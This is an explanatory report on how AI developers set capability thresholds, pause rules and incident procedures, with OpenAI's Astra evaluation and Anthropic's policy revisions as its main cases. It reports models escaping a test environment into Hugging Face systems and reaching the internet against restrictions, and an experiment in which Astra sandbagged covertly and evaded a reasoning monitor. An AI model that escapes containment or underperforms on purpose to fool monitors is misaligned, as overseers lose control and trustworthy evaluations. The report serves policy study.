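# Incident response and capability-triggered pauses at AI developers, and whether the rules are followed

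## Why developers commit in advance, and what a procedure contains

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written down in advance what they will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, something goes wrong, or computing power runs short. OpenAI adopted one such rule in August 2026. Software monitors the company's models during training and testing, and pages staff when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule first appeared in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), about five weeks after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

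Rules of this kind are about three years old. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first trial followed that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By the end of that year, Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI had published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In these documents, called safety frameworks, a developer states publicly which capabilities or events require which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, calls the structure "if-then". If a model shows a certain ability, the developer adds certain protections or stops.

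In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks. By then, governments had also begun to set requirements. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar requirements for its signatories. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both.

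### The parts of a procedure

A procedure that people can follow has seven parts. The first is an observable, such as a test score, a log of a model's actions or the number of chips still free. The second is a trigger, the particular observation that starts the procedure. The others are someone to report the trigger, someone to decide what to do, the action itself, a restart condition (what the developer must show before work resumes), and a record of what people knew and did.

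In OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the observable is the model's behaviour, the trigger is a highest-priority alert, software does the reporting, and the safety, security and research teams decide. The rule has force because pausing is the default, so staff must prove that the alert was a false alarm in order to carry on. The published rule has no restart condition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but did not set them out.

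The reporting step looks trivial when a machine does it, but most of the other channels depend on a person. The OpenAI governance framework lists several ways an incident may come to light: automated monitoring, escalation by employees, feedback from users, a call from a regulator or the press, and review of activity on and off the company's platform. An employee who notices something odd has to recognise that it matters and tell somebody who can act. OpenAI later acknowledged that in late May 2026 an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against its restrictions. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know that the board existed. The company therefore had its observable about six weeks before the breach but had no trigger.

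Who decides depends partly on how much time there is. An urgent alert at night goes to whoever is on call. For release decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. This process suits decisions that can take weeks, but it leaves them with executives who are also responsible for the company's revenue. That is one reason to keep a record of the decision, since without it nobody can later check whether the leaders rejected a warning or never received one.

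The same default can apply to work that has raised no alarm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. This documentation would serve as both a restart condition and a record. OpenAI described the full version, a rigorous argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

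### Three occasions for using one

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires a response, even if nothing has gone wrong. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI responded because tests had not provided enough reassurance, and it had time to plan its response.

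An incident is an event in which a model or its safeguards behaved in a way that caused harm or could have. Capability thresholds concern what a model could do, whereas an incident provides evidence of what it did, and the developer may have only minutes to act. Incident procedures also cover problems that pre-release tests missed. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early proposal for such procedures, started from these missed risks and called for developers, standards bodies and regulators to agree on a single industry-wide approach.

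A shortage of computing power is the least dramatic occasion and the easiest to overlook, since the model may be no more dangerous than it was the day before. But a shortage can weaken the protection around the model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so 100 units of monitored work need 120 units of capacity. If capacity falls by a tenth, to 108, the developer can cut the work to 90 units and keep full monitoring with the other 18, or it can keep all 100 units of work and leave 8 for monitoring. Either choice is a budget adjustment that sets off no alarm, and unless a rule already reserves a share for monitoring, it will have to compete with customers and research deadlines for the same chips.

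A developer can also have two reasons to pause at the same time. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding when it slowed its work in August 2026, which makes it harder to tell which procedure, if any, led to the pause.

### Four things that can stop

A developer that says "We have paused" may have stopped one or more of four activities: training, which changes the model; evaluation, which tests what it can do; internal use, in which employees do practical work with a model that the public often does not yet have; and release, which makes the model available to customers. It can stop any one of these and continue the other three. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats pausing internal training and holding back a finished model as separate measures. It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it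 moves to the public.

The frameworks differ in which stages they cover. OpenAI's requires safeguards to be in place before a model at the level it calls High goes to customers. At the Critical level, it requires them during development too, whether or not the company plans a release. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared at the end of 2025, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for release, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had neither. A promise to hold back a release does not prevent a model from causing damage while it is still inside the company, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026.

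A pause can apply to internal use alone. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew employees' access to a new model that worked on tasks for long periods and had exposed security weaknesses while doing so. The company built new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

Evaluation is awkward to pause because a developer that stops all testing cannot gather the evidence it would need to restart. But testing can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation of hacking skill, in which the models ran with fewer safeguards than the versions sold to customers. OpenAI dealt with this in August by holding back its largest planned training run while it carried out smaller-scale training and tests, and by moving safety work to the newly secured systems first.

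A company that serves a model from its own computers can restrict or withdraw it after release, but it loses that ability once anyone can download the model. *Deployment corrections* therefore leaves open-source models out of its scheme. To be effective, a rule for those models has to apply before release.

### Why write the rule beforehand

Developers commit in advance partly for speed, since thirty minutes is not long enough to work out who is in charge. The larger reason is that people judge a pause differently once they know when it would happen and what they would lose by it, a problem economists have studied for half a century.

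Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who picks the best action at each moment can end up worse off than one who keeps to a rule. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once the houses stand, defences are worth their cost, and the government pays. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build. The plan was the best one when the government made it but not when the time came to carry it out, although nothing unexpected had happened. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it can arise without bad motives. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, contrasted it with complaints about greedy despots, which are easy to explain, whereas Kydland and Prescott had found the problem even in a society of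 identical households.

If engineers at an AI developer expect their leaders to waive a pause whenever a launch is close, they have less reason to finish the safeguards early. The safeguards are then missing when the pause is triggered, so the pause would be long and expensive, and waiving it looks sensible. If everyone had believed the rule would be followed, the pause would have been shorter or unnecessary.

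A rule can also be too strict. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analysed a person who wants to save but knows that they will be tempted to spend and may also have real needs that outsiders cannot verify. Allowing no freedom would prevent the person from meeting those needs, while allowing complete freedom would let them give in to temptation and call it a need. Under certain assumptions about how needs vary, they found that the best rule requires the person to save at least a fixed amount and lets them choose freely above it. The equivalent for a developer would be a minimum set of safeguards that nobody may waive, with discretion over anything beyond it. The comparison is loose because outsiders can partly check a developer's excuses, which is a reason to write down the acceptable ones.

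### A pause whose cost rises

Suppose that continuing after a trigger carries a 5% chance of losing 1,000 units, an expected loss of 50. When the developer writes its rule, a pause would mean a loss of 30. By the time the trigger comes, a rival has caught up, and a pause would mean a loss of 60.

| | When the developer writes the rule | When the trigger comes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from continuing | 50 | 50 |
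| Cost of pausing | 30 | 60 |
| Cheaper choice | Pause, by 20 | Continue, by 10 |
| Chance of the loss at which both cost the same | 3% | 6% |

The developer continues. Has it broken a promise, or responded correctly to new facts?

Whether the developer is justified in revising the rule depends first on whether the facts were new. Rivals do catch up, and the developer presumably knew this when it wrote the rule. If it put the chance at *q*, the expected loss from an unconditional promise to pause was 30 + 30*q*, which is below 50 as long as *q* is less than two thirds. A developer that thought the chance was even would have expected a loss of 45 and still made the promise. The loss of 60 is then the bad outcome of a gamble it accepted, and continuing breaks the promise. The case for revising the rule is much better if the loss rose because of something the developer had never considered.

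They could instead have written a rule to pause unless a rival has caught up. The exception avoids a loss of 10 whenever it applies, or 10*q* on average. But somebody has to judge whether it applies, and that person may badly want to continue. Suppose the judge wrongly invokes the exception in a share *m* of the cases where no rival has caught up. Each such mistake loses 20, so the exception is worth having only if 10*q* is greater than 20(1 − *q*)*m*. The judge must therefore be more reliable when *q* is lower. If *q* is one half, *m* must be below one half, and if *q* is one quarter, *m* must be below one sixth.

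The 5% is also uncertain. At the higher cost, a manager who believes the risk is 5% continues and a colleague who believes it is 7% pauses, and nobody has a method precise enough to show which of them is right. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates of risk from frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from consulting experts. Making the estimate before the launch date is known at least removes the temptation to lower it to meet that date.

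The comparison also depends on whose costs are counted. The extra 30 is largely business that moves to the rival. The developer loses it, but the public mostly does not, and the public may bear much of the loss of 1,000. For the public, the pause could still cost about 30 against 50. The developer's best reply is that the rival may be less careful, so a pause could send customers to a more dangerous model. The Forum's members have not settled how to treat this. Some measure risk against a fixed historical standard, which can put a careful company at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Others count only the risk that their model adds to what is already on the market. The Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which each developer treats the last one's lapse as the new normal.

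To settle the question in advance, a developer has to state in writing whether a rival's progress is a reason to continue at all and, if so, what evidence establishes that progress and who judges it, preferably someone with no stake in the launch. It should also state how large a loss, if any, would end the commitment, and record the estimates behind the commitment so that a later reader can see what changed. Any amendment should apply only to triggers that have not yet occurred. If the developer committed to pause "regardless of what competitors do", continuing breaks the promise even when the expected benefits outweigh the harms. If the commitment doesn't mention competitors, the developer and its critics can disagree about whether continuing is a correction or a betrayal, and neither can show the other to be wrong.

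The other solution is to keep the cost from rising. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, OpenAI called on the leading developers to adopt shared capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. In the example, a rival that has to stop at the same point cannot use the pause to take customers, so the cost stays near 30 and the original rule still gives the right answer. OpenAI's call does not bind its competitors.

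## Capability thresholds and how a crossing is established

A shared threshold is useful only if developers can tell when a model has crossed it. No single test measures whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. To decide whether a model poses the danger a threshold describes, a developer goes through several steps, most of which require judgement.

### From a danger to a finding

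The first step is a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify the attacker, the stages of the attack, the likely damage and the bottlenecks that AI could remove. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could kill or severely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, not possible with earlier tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

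The developer then writes the threshold. It can't let novices try to make a pathogen to test whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it uses proxies. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the real threshold. One test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the cut-off as 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored when SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested 36 virologists on the questions. Astra scored 56%.

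A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, a task researchers call elicitation. Under the framework, testers are therefore meant to use the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. The way refusals are counted can also change whether a model reaches a cut-off. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, well below the cut-off of 80%. OpenAI also calculates a cautious score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, and Astra's refusals, about 16 in all, raised its score to 90%.

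Experts may then examine the model more closely through attempted misuse, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more research. The group does not have to follow the test scores, since OpenAI says its findings also reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If every score is below its cut-off, the group may end the assessment there. OpenAI promises to publish the results for major releases, so outsiders may not hear of a crossing until shortly before launch.

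### How three developers word their thresholds

The table compares thresholds from three developers. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Path to Astra* (2026), and meeting either of the two conditions is enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. *CB Threat Models* reproduces CB-1 as it stood in April 2026, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarises CB-2 as Anthropic reworded it in May. Google DeepMind's wording, which METR reproduced, is from September 2025, and the company has since updated its framework.

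| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Words that leave discretion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity, first condition | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | "many", "hardened", "critical" |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity, second condition | Plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a general goal | "novel", "hardened" |
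| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "significantly", "serious potential" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon | "functionally", "world-leading" |
| Google DeepMind, first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" | "uplift", "reference scenarios", "severe" |

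Thresholds that use terms like "significantly help" or "uplift" need a baseline for comparison. Google DeepMind compared the harm with what would be expected without generative AI, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Without a fixed baseline, a developer that compared each model only with the previous one might never find a significant difference, even if many small gains had added up to a large one.

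### How OpenAI found Astra to be Critical

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, and the company published much of its evidence. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It cited expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. On August 18, it still called the evidence "preliminary". It designated Astra Critical on September 1, two days before the model's release.

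OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. This public benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine used in web browsers, and measures how far a model gets in exploiting each one. The score was the most striking but also one of the least reliable, because the flaws were already public and Astra might have learned about them in training, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different published one.

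OpenAI then assembled 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cut-off. Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results are much better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that were still unpublished at its cut-off.

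Other tests gave similar results. Astra fully solved 99.2% of 262 reverse-engineering challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. Astra succeeded on ten of 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally to run and contain programs, while Sol succeeded on one.

None of these tests quite matched the threshold, which requires a model to succeed without human help against hardened systems, meaning systems with extra layers of protection. OpenAI's security experts therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked it to try the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also succeeded against the operating system within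 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, reached a more qualified conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one of Astra's browser successes, the test setup had switched off a layer of protection that ordinary users would have.

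The two sets of results conflict on whether the model met the "hardened" requirement, which is part of both of OpenAI's conditions. The targets differed, and the time and computing power available may have differed too. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has withheld the names of its targets to protect systems that may still be vulnerable. One browser and one operating system are also a small sample from which to conclude that a model can break into "many" critical systems. OpenAI's summary of the finding refers to "well-protected" systems, a looser term than the threshold's "hardened".

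On a strict reading, the published evidence falls somewhat short of the written threshold, but OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical is still reasonable. Browsers and operating systems protect many other systems, so wrongly deciding that Astra was safe could have done far more harm than wrongly deciding that it was Critical. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to reach the opposite conclusion, which makes its finding easier to believe.

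### Acting without proof

On August 7 OpenAI responded to a threshold crossing that it could not rule out but had not yet confirmed. Developers had already done the same with thresholds for biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, an earlier version of CB-1 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

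Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, and rated it High for biology. OpenAI had warned in June that such a rating was likely (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI, too, lacked definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help. It took the same approach to Astra's biology rating. Astra scored above the cut-off on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy, and laboratory studies might still change the conclusion, so OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

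Under this approach, a developer must rule out a crossing before it can relax safeguards, so a weak test leaves them in place and gives the developer a reason to fund a better one. If the developer instead had to prove a crossing before acting, the same test would let the model proceed without added safeguards.

However, a precautionary finding is easiest to make when it causes little disruption. In 2025, both companies could apply safeguards and still release their products. A finding at OpenAI's Critical level can interrupt research, so managers have more reason to ask for proof first. Repeated precaution can also lead to every model receiving a rating by default, and the rating then no longer helps the company decide which models need extra care. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model might be High for cybersecurity.

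### How wide a warning margin must be

A developer cannot respond in time to a crossing that happens between two tests. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/4 over *t* months, or about 1.7 between tests three months apart and 2.8 between tests six months apart. A model just below the warning line at one test can be that much more capable by the next. The line must therefore be below the threshold by at least that factor, and by more if safeguards take time to install.

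| Time between tests | Time to install safeguards | Growth over the whole period | Highest safe warning line, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.7 times | 59% |
| 6 months | None | 2.8 times | 35% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2.4 times | 42% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 times | 25% |

These figures assume accurate tests. If testers draw out only two thirds of a model's ability, a model that is really at 59% of the threshold will appear to be at about 40%, so the warning line has to drop by the same proportion. Faster progress also lowers the line. With a doubling time of three months, growth between tests rises to a factor of 2 for the shorter interval and 4 for the longer one.

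The calculation also needs a scale on which doubling makes sense, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Most safety tests are scored as a percentage, which cannot keep doubling and can change abruptly. OpenAI's models scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and 76% in November, according to Axios. A developer with a warning line at 50% and a threshold at 70% would have had no warning in August and found both lines crossed in November.

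Because capability often jumps with a new model, it makes more sense to test each new model, including during its training, than to test on a fixed schedule. OpenAI requires its automated tests before release and adds an earlier check during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk by then. The earlier check matters most for the Critical level, where a model may be dangerous long before anyone plans to release it. But because the check depends on a forecast, it could miss an unexpected jump.

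In an April 2026 update to its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework in certain domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes them as points at which the company begins assessment and protection before a model reaches the more serious Critical Capability Level. Whether this gives enough warning depends on how far apart the two levels are and how often the company tests.

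### Other sources of error

Developers also run out of useful tests. A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it, so it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to identify High cybersecurity ability because they were saturated. New tests avoid this problem but have no track record, and their cut-offs involve more guesswork.

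OpenAI revised its tests for Critical biological ability, keeping one, retiring two and adding three. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four current tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the cut-offs for the new tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Most of the scores were far enough below the cut-offs that modestly lower ones would have given the same answer. On two of the new tests, Astra's best scores were 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. The greater doubt is whether the tests measure the right ability, because they involve predicting the results of biological experiments, whereas the threshold concerns creating a dangerous new threat.

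Cut-offs based on human performance can also be fragile. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI set the cut-off at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among only 12 experts. The cut-off therefore depends on how two or three people happened to perform.

The test itself may be faulty. In one of the retired biology tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one was correct, because a variable name in the test software revealed it. Astra then scored zero, although the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%. That result seems unlikely to reflect the ability OpenAI wanted to measure.

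A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately missed, compared with nearly all of those Sol deliberately missed. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

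The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but provides little evidence about whether the model would do so unprompted. The possibility casts doubt on OpenAI's findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, because both rely partly on low scores. It doesn't cast doubt on the Critical finding for cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake a successful break-in. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious estimate of what the model could have scored. Google DeepMind has made "stealth and situational awareness" one of its tracked capabilities in the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

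The developer can also influence whether a crossing is found. OpenAI chooses the tests, sets the cut-offs, grades the results and decides what they mean. For Astra, it adjusted the scoring of one public hacking benchmark. It also added a second round of grading to another, after finding that the public grader could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw. OpenAI gave technical reasons for both changes, and they may well have improved the tests. But each change makes it harder to compare one model with the last, and a developer that wanted a particular result would have many small ways to get it. Outside testers such as Irregular and SecureBio reduce this risk, although they depend on the developer for access.

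### Whether a threshold should be vague

Much of this discretion is deliberate. In a passage quoted by METR, Microsoft defends thresholds expressed in words because they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Nobody has seen an AI-assisted biological attack on a catastrophic scale, so nobody knows which test score would have predicted it. AiNews reported that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged growing uncertainty about how to measure thresholds, particularly in biology. Detailed thresholds could also create a security risk, since describing exactly what a model must do to enable an attack could help an attacker.

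A precise threshold can also fail to measure how dangerous a model is. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared five developers' frameworks as they stood in 2025. xAI had the most precise thresholds. One required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The institute noted that this number was not tied to any specific threat. The threshold measures how often the model answers, so a developer could meet it with a highly dangerous model that usually refuses.

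The institute raised the opposite objection to the other frameworks, finding no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests or scores. Without one, outsiders cannot establish that a developer has missed a crossing, and the developer's own staff cannot easily do so either. The European Union's code of practice likewise calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

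Vague wording is also easier to change without anyone being able to prove that the standard has changed. According to ConductAtlas, before May 2026 CB-2 concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic then changed it to require that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists. On its face, the new version is harder to meet, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace the best specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification in one document and, on its policy page, a revision to track the threat more closely (Anthropic, 2026). Both descriptions may be sincere, but the old wording was too loose to establish whether a given model would have crossed the threshold, so nobody can show whether any model met the old standard but not the new one.

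A developer can keep a broad threshold and still limit its own discretion by publishing the tests and cut-offs before it has the results, explaining any later change, and assuming the threshold has been crossed until it has ruled that out. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI proposed another approach in November 2026, which was to track progress partly through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for AI. Developers could compare perplexity scores more easily than judgements about "hardened" systems. But perplexity would not measure what a model could do to a power grid, and OpenAI accepts that a measure of intelligence does not guarantee that people can control the model.

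## What the pause clauses promise and how they have been rewritten

OpenAI found that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. Version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified how strong the safeguards and security for a Critical model must be. The clauses for biological weapons and AI self-improvement are almost identical. News reports have not always conveyed this requirement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI would delay release or add safeguards. It also listed persuasion as a danger the framework covers, although OpenAI had removed it sixteen months earlier.

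### What OpenAI has to halt

The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the standard, which it could do before building any of the safeguards. The framework partly fills this gap by requiring safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, though OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient. A company that wrote its standard early might never have to halt, which is a useful incentive as long as the standard is demanding.

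OpenAI does not define "further development". The phrase could cover every training run that builds on the model that crossed the threshold, and perhaps testing and internal use as well. It could also mean only more training of that model, in which case OpenAI could start on a successor.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. Company leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The group is supposed to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it is unlikely to favour a complete halt if a smaller measure might be enough. The board can reverse a decision, but the leaders don't need its agreement in advance.

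The framework's escape clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. The clause doesn't mention the halt, but a lower standard is easier to specify and to meet.

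Those conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI can take rivals into account without meeting them. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release can therefore make the same safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to invoke the escape clause or announce that it had lowered its standard.

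### What Anthropic still promises

Under its stricter first policy, from 2023, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

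Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two scenarios. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

In one scenario, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

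Neither promise applies in the case that worries people most, where one rival is close behind and careless, because Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). With gaps that small, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close.

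A model that could help someone make a biological weapon triggers neither promise unless it also crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such a model.

Even so, The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* overstated the change by reporting that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop without committing to continue. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

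| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | "Further development" at the Critical level | Development and deployment, as needed, in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
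| When the board must agree | Never in advance, but it can reverse a decision | When a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in the decision to proceed |
| What permits a restart | A written standard, followed by safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient | A strong safety argument, or protections as good as competitors' |
| Escape clause | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
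| Who can change the rule | Company leaders, after a recommendation from the advisory group | The board, after a proposal from the two executives |

When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic also needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board. This check is stronger than any in OpenAI's framework, and it applies to the argument executives would find most tempting.

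Of the other large developers in METR's comparison at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta had conditions for halting both development and release, while xAI had conditions only for halting release.

### From 2023 to the rewrites of 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the pledge to pause but made the testing rules more flexible. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Instead of specifying tests in advance, it required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. An early level of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. But the same version also added a threshold for AI research.

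In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which it put into effect later that month. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees who were also working for a government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop such people from stealing a model. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

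The change log gives a reason for each danger the standard addressed. For biological weapons, Anthropic worried that large numbers of people would gain access to an unguarded model, and thought this more likely to happen through someone bypassing its safeguards than through theft. For AI research, the main danger was sabotage by a model inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

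Anthropic gave broader reasons for version 3.0. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

OpenAI added its rival clause in April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It wrote there that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. It did not announce the rewrite until August 18, 2026, when its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that outside organisations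 would take part. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI judged Astra by the threshold it had written in 2025.

### Whether a promise that can be edited is a commitment

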